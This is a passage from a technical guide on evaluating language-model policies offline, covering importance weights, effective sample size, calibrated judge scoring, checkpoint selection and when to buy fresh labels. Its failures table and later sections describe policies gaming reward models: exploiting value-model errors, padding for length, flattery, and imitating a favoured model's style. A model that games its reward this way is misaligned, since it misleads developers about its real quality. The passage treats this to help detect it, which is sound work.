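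A low effective sample size is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is good. Capping the large weight at 2.72 raises the effective sample size to 97 without adding any information. Setting every weight to 1 raises it to its maximum, but the estimate for every policy is then the average logged reward.

Effective sample size can't detect missing responses either. In the three-response example from the discussion of coverage, the faulty policy puts 86% of its probability on a response that isn't in the log. Its effective sample size is still 82% of the log size, the same as the optimal policy's, because the measure depends only on the relative sizes of the logged weights.

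Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* when they compared five systems on 4,961 user prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the logging policy. With raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log for three systems. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the resulting estimates put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Smoothed weights are close to 1, so the estimates had probably lost most of the information that distinguished one system from another.

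One of the five systems was the logging model with a different random seed. All its weights should have been 1, but its raw effective sample size was 26%, so the recorded probabilities were unreliable. Any developer can and should run this check before trusting weights for a different model.

Landesberg and Narayan also measure coverage directly. They find the cutoff in average log-probability per token that 90% of the new policy's own responses exceed, then calculate the share of logged responses that exceed it. The share was 80% for the copy and 19–49% for the other three systems. They advise against relying on weighted logs when the share is below 70%, a threshold they set for a log of about 5,000 responses.

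The direct method did much better. Each system wrote new responses, a cheap judge model scored them, and a calibration curve converted the scores to the scale of a more expensive judge, GPT-5, which stood in for human raters. Fitting the curve required GPT-5 labels only for the logging policy's responses. The method ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw cheap scores, though four of the ten pairs involved a deliberately unhelpful system, which made them easier to rank. Calibration helped more with estimating actual quality, cutting the typical error by about 70%. Adding the weighted correction from the log didn't help.

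For open-ended text, a developer who can generate responses should normally use the direct method, with a reward model that was not used to train the policy.

### Common failures and what to check next

| Failure | Symptom | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits errors in the value model | Predicted values rise while estimated reward on held-out prompts stays flat | Score the same responses with a reward model trained on other prompts, and read those where the two disagree most |
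| Probability moves to bad responses outside the log | Chosen responses lose probability on held-out pairs | Generate a few dozen responses and read them |
| A few responses determine the estimate | Effective sample size is a small fraction of the log | Remove the ten largest weights and see how far the estimate moves |
| The reward favours length | Responses grow longer as their scores rise | Compare scores at equal length, then pad some responses and score them again |
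| The value model has learned who wrote the response | Ranking is good across sources but near chance within each | Retrain without one source and test on it |

(Reading responses is informal labelling, of course, but a developer who refuses to read any output is taking the offline rule too far.)

A symptom doesn't prove a failure, since some chosen responses should lose probability and longer responses may be better. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) treats a reward as true quality plus a bias that depends on a feature such as length, then estimates the bias and subtracts it. The method assumes that true quality doesn't vary with length on average, so if longer answers in the log explain more, it also removes some of the real difference in quality.

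Pairs edited to differ in one feature, such as padding or flattery, give cleaner evidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models chose the more structured response in 89.5% of such pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. Authorship is harder to isolate because a model's style affects everything it writes. *CHARM* (2025) found that widely used reward models overvalue responses from certain models. A policy trained on such rewards could learn to imitate a favoured model's style without matching its quality.

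### Choosing among checkpoints

A training run may save dozens of checkpoints, and trying several settings of $\tau$ multiplies that number. Picking the checkpoint with the highest estimated reward favours those whose reward is overestimated. If 20 checkpoints all have a true reward of 0.60 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest estimate will average about 0.64. Neighbouring checkpoints share some of their errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller within one run, but it grows as the developer tries more settings.

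The first remedy is to choose a checkpoint on one set of held-out prompts and evaluate it once on another. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies this rule to weighted estimates. The optimiser may use the test prompts but not their outcomes, which is enough to keep the selection from inflating the estimate.

Splitting the log doesn't remove bias from a reward model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that the bias in model-based evaluation can persist even with separate samples for training the optimisation model, training the evaluation model, optimising the policy and evaluating it. If raters throughout the log liked confident answers, reward models trained on different halves will both overrate a confident policy.

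The loss on held-out pairs isn't a reliable guide either, since DPO's loss can fall while probability moves to bad responses outside the log. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) suggests that this is why stopping very early, such as after one pass over the data, can work better than picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Consistent with this, Pipano and colleagues found that DPO's win rate fell with every further pass.

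Older work on offline reinforcement learning disagrees about how well developers can choose policies without new samples. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that estimates from logged data could reliably rank policies when the researchers chose the training algorithm and value estimator carefully. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that picking policies at random for a small number of real trials was competitive with the more sophisticated selection methods it tested. The two findings are compatible if the estimator is hard to choose. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that value-based estimators have settings of their own, which the developer also needs a way to choose. Published results seldom help because most papers report the best settings and avoid the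 problem, according to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023).

It is sensible to fix a short list of candidates and a stopping point in advance. If the leading estimates differ by less than their margins of error, the checkpoint closest to the reference policy is the safer choice because the logged data covers it best.

### What the log cannot settle, and when to buy new labels

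Analysis of the log cannot reveal a fault that its raters never saw. If no logged response invents a legal citation, the labels contain no information about how bad that is. A fault that raters consistently rewarded is worse, because it will look like a strength in every check against the log. If raters preferred flattery, a flattering policy will have high values, good calibration and a high estimated reward.

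When users of a real product choose which model to use, differences between the users can also bias a comparison of the models. For example, experts might approve of 50% of responses and novices 90%, whichever of two equally good models they use. If 80% of model A's users are experts and only 20% of model B's are, A's approval rate is 58% and B's is 82%. Importance weights can't correct this if the log doesn't record who is an expert.

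Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small batch of labels from randomly assigned models, combined with replays of each model on stored prompts, is enough to identify the models' true values. The large log is then used only to reduce error. The result applies to single responses, not long conversations, and requires the random batch to cover the kinds of output being compared.

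They tested the idea by choosing among 20 models to summarise news articles, with simulated user choices and scores from a judge model. The table shows the quality lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with picking the best model for each article.

| Labels used | Quality lost |
|---|---|
| 20 randomised | 0.0170 |
| 200 randomised | 0.0121 |
| 2,000 from user-chosen models | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 from user-chosen models | 0.0123 |

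Two hundred randomised labels did about as well as 20,000 biased ones, but 20 randomised labels did worse than the biased log. The differences are small, and a log with stronger biases would presumably have done worse.

A small batch of fresh labels can also test whether old labels still apply to a new policy. Landesberg and Narayan recommend comparing 50 to 200 fresh labels per policy with the calibrated predictions. Three of their systems passed, but for the deliberately unhelpful one, the predictions were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels on the logging policy's responses couldn't have revealed this error.

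The number of labels needed depends on what they are meant to detect. With 200 blind comparisons between the new model and the old one, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 60% from 50% but not 52% from 50%. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 55% takes nearly 800 comparisons. If raters find no serious faults in 200 randomly chosen responses, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 1.5%. Testing for rare but dangerous faults therefore requires a separate set of prompts written to provoke them.

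Fresh labels are worth buying when they could change the decision and a wrong decision would cost more than the labels. This is usually true before a public release, when coverage is poor, or when two reward models disagree about the new policy. Fresh labels are rarely worth buying to choose between checkpoints whose scores differ by half a point. A developer who uses the new labels to pick a checkpoint needs separate labels for the final score.
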